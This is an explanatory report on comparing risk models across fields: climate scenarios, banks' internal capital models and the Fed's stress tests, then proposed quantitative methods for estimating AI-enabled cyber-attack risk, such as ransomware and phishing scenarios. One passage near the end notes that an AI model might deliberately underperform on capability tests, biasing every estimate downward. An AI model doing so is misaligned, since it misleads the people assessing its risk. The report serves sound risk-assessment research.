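In SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario, carbon dioxide emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, compared with 55 billion in the new High scenario. SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor, RCP8.5, described a world without climate policy, as a baseline for comparing other futures. But researchers often called such scenarios "business as usual", which sounds like a prediction, and the scenarios had no probabilities attached to correct that impression.

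Hausfather and Peters criticized this use in 2020, and Van Vuuren and colleagues now agree that emissions on that scale are implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. The lowest of the old scenarios had the opposite problem, because they assumed that emissions would start falling rapidly in 2020.

Hausfather ran the top scenario of each generation through the same version of FaIR, so that differences in warming would come only from emissions. The top scenarios of the three earlier generations all reached between 4.6 and 4.9°C in 2100, and the new one reaches 3.3°C. SSP5-8.5 warms about 1.7°C more than a world with current policies. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of that gap to real progress and argues that the rest reflects a baseline that was never likely. He has taken a side in this dispute since 2020, and the split depends on an assumption about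 what the world would have done without climate policy, which nobody can observe.

Defenders of high-end scenarios have a reasonable case for studying extreme warming even if extreme emissions are unlikely. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* points out that warming could exceed 4°C on lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate, or if forests and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide than expected. It adds that warming in the new High scenario continues after 2100 and by about 2150 reaches the level once projected for 2100. Strong heating also makes it easier to separate a model's response from natural fluctuations. These are good reasons to run a model on SSP5-8.5, but they do not justify telling a city to expect the simulated warming by 2100.

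ScenarioMIP has dropped the scenarios without climate policy and now starts from current policies. This resembles the move from a static to a dynamic baseline in AI risk assessment. The new baseline keeps the comparison relevant, but the scenarios no longer show how much climate policy to date has achieved. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn that Medium is not the most likely scenario, though readers may well treat it as one. In May, Dingley and colleagues wrote that the change at the high end of the range had prompted misleading commentary, even from President Trump.

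### What carries over to AI risk

In an AI version of CMIP, several teams would keep their own risk models, run them on the same scenarios with the same data on attackers, and publish every step in one format. They could also run a few simple experiments, such as doubling the number of attackers or removing the AI model, to find out why their estimates differ. This would keep the variety of risk models that Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants wanted, while preventing the kind of disagreement over basic facts that arose between teams at the ammonia plant.

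CMIP's groups all simulate the same planet, though, while each AI developer assesses its own AI model. Common scenarios alone would therefore not make the developers' estimates comparable. Several teams would also have to run their risk models on each developer's AI model. Developers would need to share test results with outsiders, including results that might help an attacker, a risk that climate groups don't face when they publish their simulations.

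The larger difference is that climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of observations. Those checks have exposed errors that most models share. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly and the eastern part has cooled slightly, while the models on average show the opposite pattern. Dunne and colleagues report that observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of or outside the range that CMIP6 models produced. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed these errors. AI risk analysts can test single steps of a scenario, but they have no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to check their overall estimates against.

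Even in climate science, comparing models with the record mainly tests their physics. Emissions depend on what people choose to do, and modellers assigned them no probabilities because they could not agree on any. In AI risk, people's choices matter from the first term of the equation, the number of attackers who will try. An AI developer that followed ScenarioMIP's example could report how much harm its AI model would add if 200 groups attacked each year, but not whether the model's risk exceeds a threshold.

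## Bank capital: rules that rest on banks' own risk models

Bank supervisors set a threshold and let large banks supply many of the estimates they compare with it. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The riskier its loans, the more capital it needs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, writes the international rules, called the Basel accords. Since 2007 these rules have combined a common formula with banks' own estimates.

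### What one loan costs in capital

The first Basel accord, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed risk weight. An ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%, and the bank needed capital worth 8% of the weighted amount. A €10 million loan therefore required €800,000 of capital, whether the borrower was solid or struggling. Since struggling borrowers pay higher interest, banks had a reason to choose the riskiest borrowers in each category.

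Under the second accord, a bank with an approved risk model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. The table shows the result for a €10 million loan under the rules' standard assumptions that the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and that the loan runs for two and a half years.

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
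|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 49% | €396,000 |
| 0.5% | 70% | €557,000 |
| 1% | 92% | €739,000 |
| 2% | 115% | €919,000 |

A bank that estimates a 0.5% probability of default instead of 1% needs about €182,000 less capital for the same loans, enough to support another €3.3 million of similar lending. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a lower estimate saves the bank money. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to underestimate risk if its own estimate decided whether it could release a model.

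A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of the weighted amounts. Supervisors and investors compare banks by their capital ratios, which are capital divided by risk-weighted assets. The ratios are comparable only if different banks would give the same loan about the same weight.

### Thirty-two banks and one list of borrowers

In 2013 the Basel Committee published two kinds of exercise comparing banks' risk models, one of which covered trading positions. For its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 15 banks ran their models on identical test portfolios. The committee also found considerable variation in the figures banks had published, but the banks disclosed too little to explain it. In a second round, it found that the spread in banks' results typically grew as trading positions became more complex.

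The other exercise concerned loans, which account for most of the differences in banks' overall risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank reported its estimated chance of default for every borrower on the list that it was exposed to. Banks also approved to estimate losses reported the share of the loan they expected to lose in a default. The banks used these estimates in their real capital calculations in June 2012, so they had no opportunity to prepare special answers.

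The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The next table gives the standard deviation of the banks' risk weights, measured as a percentage difference from the median. The committee recalculated it after replacing each bank's default estimate with the median, and again after doing the same with the loss estimates.

| Borrowers | Banks' own estimates | Same default estimate | Same loss estimate |
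|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
| Large companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

The banks disagreed most where they had the least data. Governments rarely default, and the middle half of the banks' loss estimates for many of them spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks applied one fixed loss figure to most of their borrowers, and that figure differed from bank to bank. During visits, several banks with unusual results told supervisors that they had applied data from medium-sized companies to large ones.

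To measure the effect, the committee assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10% and then replaced its risk weights for these borrowers with the median ones. The ratios changed by between −2.2 and +1.8 percentage points, and 22 of the 32 stayed within one point of 10%. Eight of the other ten ratios rose, because those banks had been more cautious than the median. The calculation assumes that a bank's retail lending is average. If banks deviated as much on all their loans as on these, the effect would be considerably larger.

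The committee did not know the true risk, so it stressed that a bank far from the median was not necessarily wrong. It also did not want all banks to use one method, since banks that manage risk the same way may all respond to a shock by selling the same assets.

### Closer estimates after a decade of common rules

In 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for EU banks and their supervisors, began to harmonize how banks build their models. It set a common definition of default and issued guidelines on estimating the probability of default and the resulting losses. It also compares the banks' estimates every year.

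The latest results, from the EBA (2026), suggest that the rules have had some effect. The range of banks' average default estimates for company loans, excluding the most extreme banks at either end, narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of the banks remained about as far apart, so most of the change came from banks outside that group moving closer to the rest. Loss estimates show no clear trend. They are harder to harmonize because what a bank recovers also depends on its collateral and on national insolvency law.

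The same banks estimate default chances a second time for their financial accounts, under rules that leave more choice of method and set no minimum values. For one large group of company loans, the accounting estimates varied almost twice as much between banks as the regulatory ones (a standard deviation of 74% of the average, against 40%). Some of the extra spread is intended, because accounting estimates are supposed to respond to current economic conditions. The regulatory estimates are also closer together partly because regulators prescribe some of the numbers. For example, regulators did not accept an average loss estimate below 10% on home mortgages, so banks at that minimum reported the same number even if they disagreed about the risk. Many banks' accounting estimates were below 10%.

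The EBA also tested whether differences between borrowers explained the remaining spread. It grouped banks by their average default rate over ten years. Banks with more defaults reported higher estimates on average, but the groups overlapped widely, and banks with similar records still reported quite different chances of default. The EBA plans to investigate whether differences in calibration, length of data series or safety margins explain the variation.

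Supervisors judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios they found 10 to 13% of estimates too low without good reason, while the share that was too high without good reason rarely exceeded 5%, so the mistakes lean towards lower capital. On average, banks' default estimates were still above the ten-year default rates for every type of loan, so these mistakes don't show that banks understate risk overall. Harmonization has also been slow. Banks were supposed to finish most of the changes by January 2022, but some expected to need until 2026.

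### Estimates that count and estimates that do not

Honest teams can reach different estimates, as the ammonia plant exercises showed. To find out whether financial incentives also affect the estimates, researchers need cases in which two banks assess the same borrower but only one gains from a low risk estimate. The introduction of the second Basel accord in Germany created many such cases.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the capital requirement depended on the bank's own default estimate for some of its loans but not for others. The 45 banks reported estimates for both kinds of loan. Two of them might have lent to the same company, one with the loan already under the new rules and the other still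 waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that this company would default within a year.

Banks' default estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they set the capital requirement than when they did not. At the median estimate of 0.38%, that reduces the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. If banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new rules, an increase of 76%. Estimates that did not affect capital were not biased downward relative to actual defaults.

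Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company removes differences between borrowers, so supervisors approving the safest portfolios first would not explain the lower estimates. Lenders also seem to have seen the danger, since they charged at least as much interest on the loans with the lower estimates. The credit register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them for a smaller set of loans. The understatement was also larger at banks that were short of capital.

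The bias was concentrated in loans made after the reform. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, its risk estimate did not change significantly, so the evidence does not suggest that staff were quietly editing numbers. Behn and colleagues compare this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Supervisors who only check whether a bank has altered a model's output would probably miss the problem.

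In the United States, groups of banks often share one large loan, so several banks estimate the same borrower's chance of default at the same time. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied 15 banks and 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median for the loan and found that banks with lower capital ratios reported lower risk. At the extreme, the average estimates of a low-capital and a high-capital bank differed by one percentage point. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change risk-weighted assets by 33%.

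Plosser and Santos found that, after controlling for lasting differences between banks, a bank's risk estimates still tended to fall relative to its peers' when its own capital ratio fell, so habitual optimism at weakly capitalized banks doesn't seem to explain the pattern. It was stronger for loans to privately owned companies, about which outsiders know less. Weakly capitalized banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that their loan officers relied on information missing from the reported numbers.

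The median is a weak guide to accuracy because, on average, only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on any one loan. Behn and colleagues' comparison with actual defaults is stronger evidence. The two studies also differ on where the bias is greatest. The German banks understated risk most for the safest companies, which the researchers attribute to a formula that rewards even small cuts in estimated risk for those companies. The American banks' bias was greater for riskier borrowers, and Plosser and Santos explain that the formula requires larger cuts there to save the same capital. Because the same incentive can explain both patterns, neither pattern confirms it. The case therefore rests mainly on the other evidence, above all the German comparison of estimates that counted toward capital requirements with estimates that did not.

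Plosser and Santos also warn that a bank that expects supervisors to question outliers may report what it thinks other banks will report. The estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate, and a comparison like the EBA's could not distinguish this from real improvement.

### A floor under the banks' own estimates

In 2017 the Basel Committee responded with the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. In the European Union the floor started at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The committee also stopped banks from using their own loss estimates for large companies and other banks, the kind of estimate that had caused most of the spread in 2013.

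Suppose three banks each have €9 billion of capital and loans that the standard formula weights at €100 billion.

| Bank | Risk-weighted assets, own models | Capital ratio, own models | Risk-weighted assets with the floor | Capital ratio with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €90bn | 10% | €90bn | 10% |
| B | €60bn | 15% | €72.5bn | 12.4% |
| C | €45bn | 20% | €72.5bn | 12.4% |

The floor limits how far an optimistic model can lower a bank's capital requirement. If the three banks' loans are equally risky, their ratios should be the same, and the floor shrinks the error from ten points to 2.4. If C's loans really are half as risky as A's, the floor hides most of the difference and makes C indistinguishable from B. C also gains nothing from making its loans safer, and it could take on riskier loans without needing more capital until its own models' figure reached €72.5 billion.

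The 72.5% floor is a compromise. A higher floor would leave less room for understated estimates, but at 100% no bank could gain from having a better model than the standard one, and banks would again have an incentive to pick the riskiest borrowers in each category.

The economist Jean-Edouard Colliard argues in a theoretical paper written at the European Central Bank that floors can have the opposite of the intended effect. Banks bound by a floor lend less, which raises interest rates and makes optimistic models more attractive to other banks. He would instead penalize banks that report low risk weights and then suffer unusual losses. This would reward accuracy directly, but only if losses occur often enough to expose bad models and the bank can still pay the penalty after a loss.

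### One supervisory model for every bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models rather than the banks' in its annual stress test. It writes a scenario of a severe recession, collects detailed data on the largest banks' loans and trading positions, and projects each bank's losses and income. Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's projected capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.8%, and planned dividends would use up another 0.4 percentage points, the bank must hold a buffer of 3.6% on top of the ordinary minimum.

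Under the Fed's models, two banks with the same loans should get the same projected losses, so neither can gain by making its own model more lenient. If banks report their data correctly, differences in results reflect differences in what they hold. But if the Fed's models project losses of 6% on a type of property loan that would really lose 10%, every bank with such loans will have too small a buffer. This is a correlated error, like those from a shared earthquake model. The nuclear regulator uses its own plant models mainly to check the owners' studies, whereas the Fed's results directly set requirements for banks.

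For years the Fed described its models in general terms, and from 2019 it also published projected loss rates for sample portfolios, but it withheld the full details, mainly to keep banks from gaming the models. If the details were public, banks might see that the models project the same 6% loss for the property loans whose risk is underestimated as for a safer kind of loan. The property loans pay more interest and need no more capital, so banks would buy them. An error that had affected banks according to what they happened to own would then lead all of them to buy the same assets.

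The Fed also feared that banks would copy its models instead of developing their own views of risk. Ben Bernanke, then its chair, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture" vulnerable to a single failure. This is a strong objection to publishing a shared model, because the banks' own models would no longer be an independent check on it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A bank's buffer can change from year to year for reasons the bank cannot check, which makes it hard for managers to plan lending or dividends. Because the buffer is binding, banks argue that the public should be able to comment on the models, as it can on other federal rules. In December 2024 several banking and business associations sued the Fed on these grounds. The secrecy is also incomplete, because banks see the results every year and can work out some of the models' behaviour from them. This is easier for a bank with a large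 modelling staff.

Outside experts could also find errors that the Fed's staff have missed. Banks have the most expertise and the strongest motive to look, but mainly for errors that make their buffers too large, and they have little reason to report errors in their favour. Disclosure would therefore correct errors in both directions only if academics and other independent analysts examined the models as closely as the banks did.

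In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish full documentation of its stress test models and to ask for public comment before making material changes to them. It also proposed to publish its method for designing scenarios and to take comments on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led its bank supervision until earlier that year, opposed the proposals and argued that they would weaken the test. During a comment period, the Fed may have to keep using a model it already knows to be wrong.

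In February 2026 the Fed finalized the scenarios for that year's stress test. It also voted to keep the banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models revised in response to public comments.

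## Quantitative methods proposed for AI risk, worked through on cyber attacks

Banks and supervisors have a capital formula, though they argue about the numbers that go into it. For AI risk, researchers are still proposing a formula. The non-profit SaferAI published its proposal in three linked reports in December 2025. Chloé Touzet and colleagues made the general argument. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turned that argument into a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack.

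Touzet and colleagues studied five safety-critical fields and recommended an approach that, like probabilistic risk assessment, combines scenario building with estimation. Murray and colleagues explain why AI developers need both. They need scenarios because two capabilities that seem harmless when tested separately may be dangerous together, which can't be seen from benchmark scores alone. They need estimates because a scenario without numbers is hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its builders have to look for the mistake, but they wouldn't have to if the forecast were only for a "significant" rise.

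The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parameters.
3. Estimate the parameters for a world without useful AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate what an AI model can do.
5. Estimate how each parameter changes as benchmark scores rise.
6. Combine the parameters into an estimate of yearly loss.

### Nine attacks out of 560 combinations

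An analyst describes each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method of attack, or vector. For attackers, Murray and colleagues use a scale from the research organization RAND that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They group targets using American and British lists of critical industries, and take their starting list of vectors from a study of real incidents in Google's records. Combining lists like these can give 560 scenarios. The team kept nine, favouring attacks with a long history and dropping unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

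| Attacker | Attack | Expected yearly loss with the best AI of October 2025, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur (OC1) | Phishing, then altering an invoice to redirect the payment | Higher |
| One to three people (OC2) | Buying stolen passwords, copying a firm's data and threatening to publish it | Higher |
| One to three people (OC2) | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
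| About ten professionals (OC3) | Flooding a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm | Higher |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Leading state-level institution (OC4) | Cutting power at a regional electricity utility | Higher |
| Leading state-level institution (OC4) | Cutting power at a multi-state utility | Higher |
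| Top cyber unit of a leading state (OC5) | Stealing designs from an aerospace contractor | Lower |

The seven increases are weak evidence about cyber attacks in general because the team had excluded attacks in which they expected AI to have little effect. The preference for familiar attacks may instead make the results understate the risk. Experts suggested that AI could produce new combinations, such as AI agents that attack self-driving vehicles with AI worms. Murray and colleagues left these out because they expect them to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for a one-year estimate, but a developer who treated the nine scenarios as a complete list could miss an attack that only its own AI model makes possible.

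### Ransomware against a small firm

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. In this scenario, a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million exploits a flaw in one of the firm's internet-facing web applications. The firm has 75 to 250 employees and $10–50 million in revenue. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

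To turn this into a risk model, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group per year × probability of success × damage per success

They split the earlier equation's attempts in two because AI might attract new groups or let existing ones work faster.

The team estimates the probability of success step by step, drawing the steps from the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining access, moving between computers and copying data out. A tactic becomes a step in the risk model only if failing at it would end the attack. The team sometimes gives reconnaissance a 100% chance of success, because an attack whose planning fails never starts, and accounts for the benefit of good planning in the later steps.

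When a step can involve several techniques, the analyst must also decide how they relate. Suppose two techniques succeed independently, with probabilities of 30% and 20%. If attackers need both, the step succeeds 6% of the time. If either is enough and they can try both, it succeeds 44% of the time. If they can try only one, the figure is between 20% and 30%, depending on which they pick. Two developers using the same data could therefore produce estimates for this step that differ by a factor of about seven.

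For the baseline, the team uses government and police reports, security companies' statistics and case studies, often from the previous two or three years. Failed attacks are the hardest to count because attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, while victims may hide incidents and cannot report attacks they never noticed. The baseline is meant to describe a world in which AI cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task the team uses. In support, the team notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of one benchmark (five of 40 tasks) in May 2024. But since it did solve some tasks, some of the baseline data may already include a little help from AI, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

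A cybersecurity specialist reviews each baseline. To test this, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors. They also acknowledge that starting from a finished risk model may bias a reviewer towards its numbers.

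### From benchmark scores to uplift

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI model must find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took on each. For BountyBench, they had a language model rank the tasks, and an expert checked part of the ranking.

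For the ransomware attack, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the value of each parameter, assuming that a given task was the hardest the attackers' AI model could solve. With ten parameters and five tasks for each, every expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range. The answers form a table that anyone can reuse, so a developer with a new AI model could look up the parameter values that match its benchmark scores without convening another panel.

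The results use two rows of such a table. One represents the best AI of October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model, had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The other represents saturation, where an AI model can solve every task. The benchmarks cannot distinguish such a model from a stronger one, so the table is not useful beyond that point.

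A shared table would remove many differences between developers' estimates, including some that matter. The team assumes that attackers have full use of the model, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. Two models with the same scores would therefore get the same estimate even if one were much harder to misuse. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that attackers get unrestricted access. Developers would also have to estimate that chance by a common rule.

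Developers also need a common rule for scoring AI models. The method paper counts a task as solved if the AI model succeeds more than nine times in ten, while the cyber report refers to a single attempt. A task that an AI model solves half the time would not count under the first rule and would have an even chance of counting under the second. Two developers who followed SaferAI's reports could therefore enter different scores for the same AI model.

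### Combining the estimates

Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. Analysts fit a curve to each answer. For quantities such as damage, the average of the curve is:

average = (lower end + 4 × best guess + upper end) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage is $2 million and the fitted curve runs from $1 million to $15 million. The average is $4 million, twice the best guess. Multiplying best guesses would therefore understate the expected loss whenever the high end is far above the best guess.

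The analysts combine the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each parameter, multiplies them to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times to build a distribution. Each draw uses a single expert's answers for every parameter. Suppose one expert expects 400 attempts with a 4% success rate and another expects 200 with a 2% rate. They predict 16 and 4 successful attacks, for an average of 10. Averaging the attempts and the success rates first would give 300 × 3%, or 9, because it ignores that the expert who expects more attempts also expects a higher success rate.

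The distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An expected loss of $100 million might mean $100 million every year or a 1% chance of $10 billion. Murray and colleagues say the method should allow claims about, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. It can support claims about expected damage, but they acknowledge that a regulator worried about a single disaster would need a separate estimate of the extremes.

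### What the nine risk models found

Murray and colleagues report their totals as multiples of the baseline and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For the ransomware attack on a smaller firm, risk rose with both levels of AI, but the human panel's estimates gave much larger increases than those of language models playing the part of experts, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the language models' figures for quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In the human panel's results, a small share of very high draws pulled the average above the middle half of the draws, much as one expert could dominate the Livermore earthquake study.

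Language models supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios. Some of their results look odd, notably the lower risk from ransomware against large firms and from espionage. One reason the models gave was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The other reason is that the models gave narrower uncertainty ranges, which can lower the average. In the damage example, if a model keeps $2 million as the most likely damage but narrows the range to $1–5 million, the average falls from $4 million to $2.3 million and the expected loss drops by 42%. The team noticed these narrower ranges, and a rule for keeping baseline and uplift ranges consistent would be easy to harmonize.

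With AI as of October 2025, invoice fraud that begins with phishing had the largest estimated increase in risk. The explanation generated by the language models was that AI already helps attackers write personalized emails and research their victims. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the largest increase is also the one least supported by the benchmark results that the method uses to distinguish AI models.

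No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios, though the number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor. The team calculated each factor's share from the logarithm of the ratio by which it increased. For example, if AI doubled the number of groups, raised the chance of success by half and damage by a fifth, the total would be 3.6 times as high, and the three factors would account for 54%, 32% and 14% of the increase. Two developers with the same total could use these shares to see whether their AI models add risk in the same way.

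All of these results hold defences fixed, on the view that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. In one of the OC3 risk models, the number of attacks per group that both steal and encrypt data rises substantially once AI models saturate BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for firms that track cyber crime to notice, so outsiders could test this prediction. A rise would not confirm the risk model, since AI models and attackers' habits are changing at the same time, but no rise would be a reason to revise the parameters.

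### When attack steps depend on each other

Success at two attack steps can be correlated because both depend on the same AI capability or on the attacker's skill. Suppose that half of all ransomware groups are strong and half are weak. Strong groups gain access 50% of the time and, once inside, encrypt the data 60% of the time. For weak groups, the rates are 10% and 20%. Strong groups therefore complete both steps 30% of the time and weak groups 2% of the time, which averages to 16%. Multiplying the average rates for the two steps, 30% and 40%, gives only 12%.

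Suppose one AI model raises both weak groups' chances by 20 percentage points, and another raises the strong groups' chances by the same amount.

| Case | Average chance of access | Average chance of encryption | Product of the averages | True chance of completing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| AI model that helps weak groups | 40% | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| AI model that helps strong groups | 40% | 50% | 20% | 29% |

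The true uplift is 31% for the first AI model and 81% for the second, but an analyst who assumes independence estimates 67% for both and concludes that they are equally dangerous. If every developer made the same assumption, their estimates would be reproducible but not comparable.

SaferAI's method avoids part of this problem by having experts estimate the chance of each step given that the attackers completed the previous one. In this example, five in six of the groups that gain access are strong, so the right estimate for encryption without AI is 53%, not 40%, and 30% × 53% gives the correct 16%. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how well experts make this adjustment in their heads. The risk model also fixes the type of attacker, so skill varies less than in this example.

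Conditioning on just the previous step is exact if attackers can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones. Real attackers repeat and reorder steps, as Murray and colleagues point out. Suppose an attack has three steps that groups can try in any order. Half the groups are strong, with a 50% chance of success at each step, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. The true chance of completing all three steps is 6.3%. Conditioning each step on one other step gives 5.6%, while assuming full independence gives 2.7%, so conditioning on one step captures most of the dependence in this example.

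The risk model also leaves out other links between parameters. If attacks succeed more often, more groups will probably attempt them. Murray and colleagues do not estimate how these two parameters vary together, although both depend on the AI model's benchmark scores. They also note that if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, this affects every parameter at once, and every risk model that uses the scores will underestimate risk.

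The team replies that estimating more of these links would introduce errors of its own. Experts would have to guess many more numbers from sparse data, which takes more work and raises the risk of overfitting, where a risk model reflects quirks in the data instead of real patterns. In the example, an expert who put the chance of encryption after access anywhere between 40% and 70% would get a joint chance of 12% to 21%, so a bad guess could be as wrong as ignoring the link. This is a good reason to leave out links that nobody has evidence for, but a weaker one where a common cause, such as attackers' skill, probably drives several steps. The team says that analysts could add such a cause as a single extra variable, and that it chose not to for simplicity.

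### Networks that include the defenders

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes modeling more of the links with Bayesian networks. In these networks, each variable has a few possible states, and an arrow connects it to each variable it influences. In the paper's phishing case study, the volume of AI-enabled phishing has four states and may depend on the availability of AI tools and on how well current methods detect phishing. Every variable with incoming arrows needs a probability for each of its states under each combination of its causes' states.

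SaferAI also stores its risk models as Bayesian networks, so the two proposals differ mainly in how many arrows they include. SaferAI's arrows run from the benchmarks to the parameters and from each step to the next. Murray and colleagues describe this kind of network as good for calculating the chance of a whole attack but unsuitable for most other questions. In a fuller network, analysts can also reason backwards. For example, if they learn that a ransomware group has gained access, the probability that it is a strong group rises from 50% to 83%, and the network updates the chances of the later steps.

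Assuming independence can overstate how much a defensive measure helps. Suppose better monitoring stops weak groups from encrypting anything but only reduces strong groups' chance of doing so from 60% to 50%. The average chance of encryption falls from 40% to 25%, so an analyst who assumes independence would estimate that the measure cuts successful attacks by 38%. The true chance of a successful attack falls from 16% to 12.5%, a cut of 22%, because the weak groups that the measure stops seldom reached the encryption stage.

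The September 2026 report on the 22-expert workshop also favours Bayesian networks over simpler methods that treat variables as independent, but Jackson and colleagues warn in it that large networks are hard to compute and that their probabilities are hard to estimate. A variable with four states and three causes, each also with four states, needs 192 separate probabilities, and SaferAI's experts found even 50 estimates demanding.

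In the white paper, Jackson and colleagues compare Bayesian networks with fault trees, which they find too static, and with Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. But SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation to calculate the results of a Bayesian network from ranges estimated by experts rather than historical data, so the two techniques can work together. Jackson and colleagues warn, more convincingly, that a network becomes obsolete unless someone regularly supplies new evidence and revises its structure as well as its numbers. There is also no record of intolerable outcomes to check a network against, so they suggest partial tests, such as whether it would have predicted a new kind of attack from the data available beforehand.

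### Dollars, states and bands

A third proposal, published by Wisakanto and colleagues in 2025, adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI and uses coarser numbers. As Murray and colleagues describe it, an assessor starts from an AI model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (the tools and access it has), identifies the hazards and traces the paths from each one to harm. The likelihood of a harmful scenario is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. The assessor assigns a likelihood band and a severity band, which together give one of ten risk levels. Murray and colleagues object that the choice of scenarios, though systematic, may be overwhelming. However, bands that span orders of magnitude suit the evidence, because experts who disagree by a factor of three may still choose the same band.

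For the ransomware attack on a small firm, the three methods would give different kinds of answer.

| Method | Result | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's six steps | A distribution of expected yearly loss in dollars, with and without AI | Can become states or severity bands if their boundaries are in dollars |
| Bayesian network for thresholds | A probability for each state, such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable | Gives only a rough range in dollars, and only if each state has dollar limits |
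| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | One of ten risk levels | Gives neither a loss in dollars nor a probability for each state |

Suppose that the states Low, Medium, High and Intolerable begin at $0, $10 million, $25 million and $100 million of expected yearly loss. If 5%, 55%, 35% and 5% of SaferAI's draws fall in these ranges, those percentages are the probabilities of the four states. A reader given only these probabilities cannot recover the draws. The average loss must be at least $19 million, but it has no upper limit because the top state has none, so the reader could not tell whether it exceeds a risk threshold of $30 million.

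Bands can also hide uplift completely. With 200 attempts a year and a 2% chance of success for each, the chance of at least one successful attack is 98%. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, that chance becomes 99.8%. An assessor would probably choose the same likelihood band both times, and the same severity band if each successful attack still does $5 million of damage. But the expected annual loss rises from $20 million to $30 million. Likelihood bands are better suited to rare catastrophes, where a threefold rise in a small probability could move the estimate into the next band.

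The methods' inputs do not match either. Wisakanto and colleagues' formula has no separate term for the number of attackers, so an assessor has to include it in the chance of misuse. SaferAI's risk models take the AI model's capability from its benchmark scores and have no term for the chance that the capability exists. Developers could still make it possible to convert between methods by publishing every parameter with its range, along with the links they assumed between steps. A regulator could then recalculate all the results in one format, which would not be possible from a published risk level or a single dollar figure.

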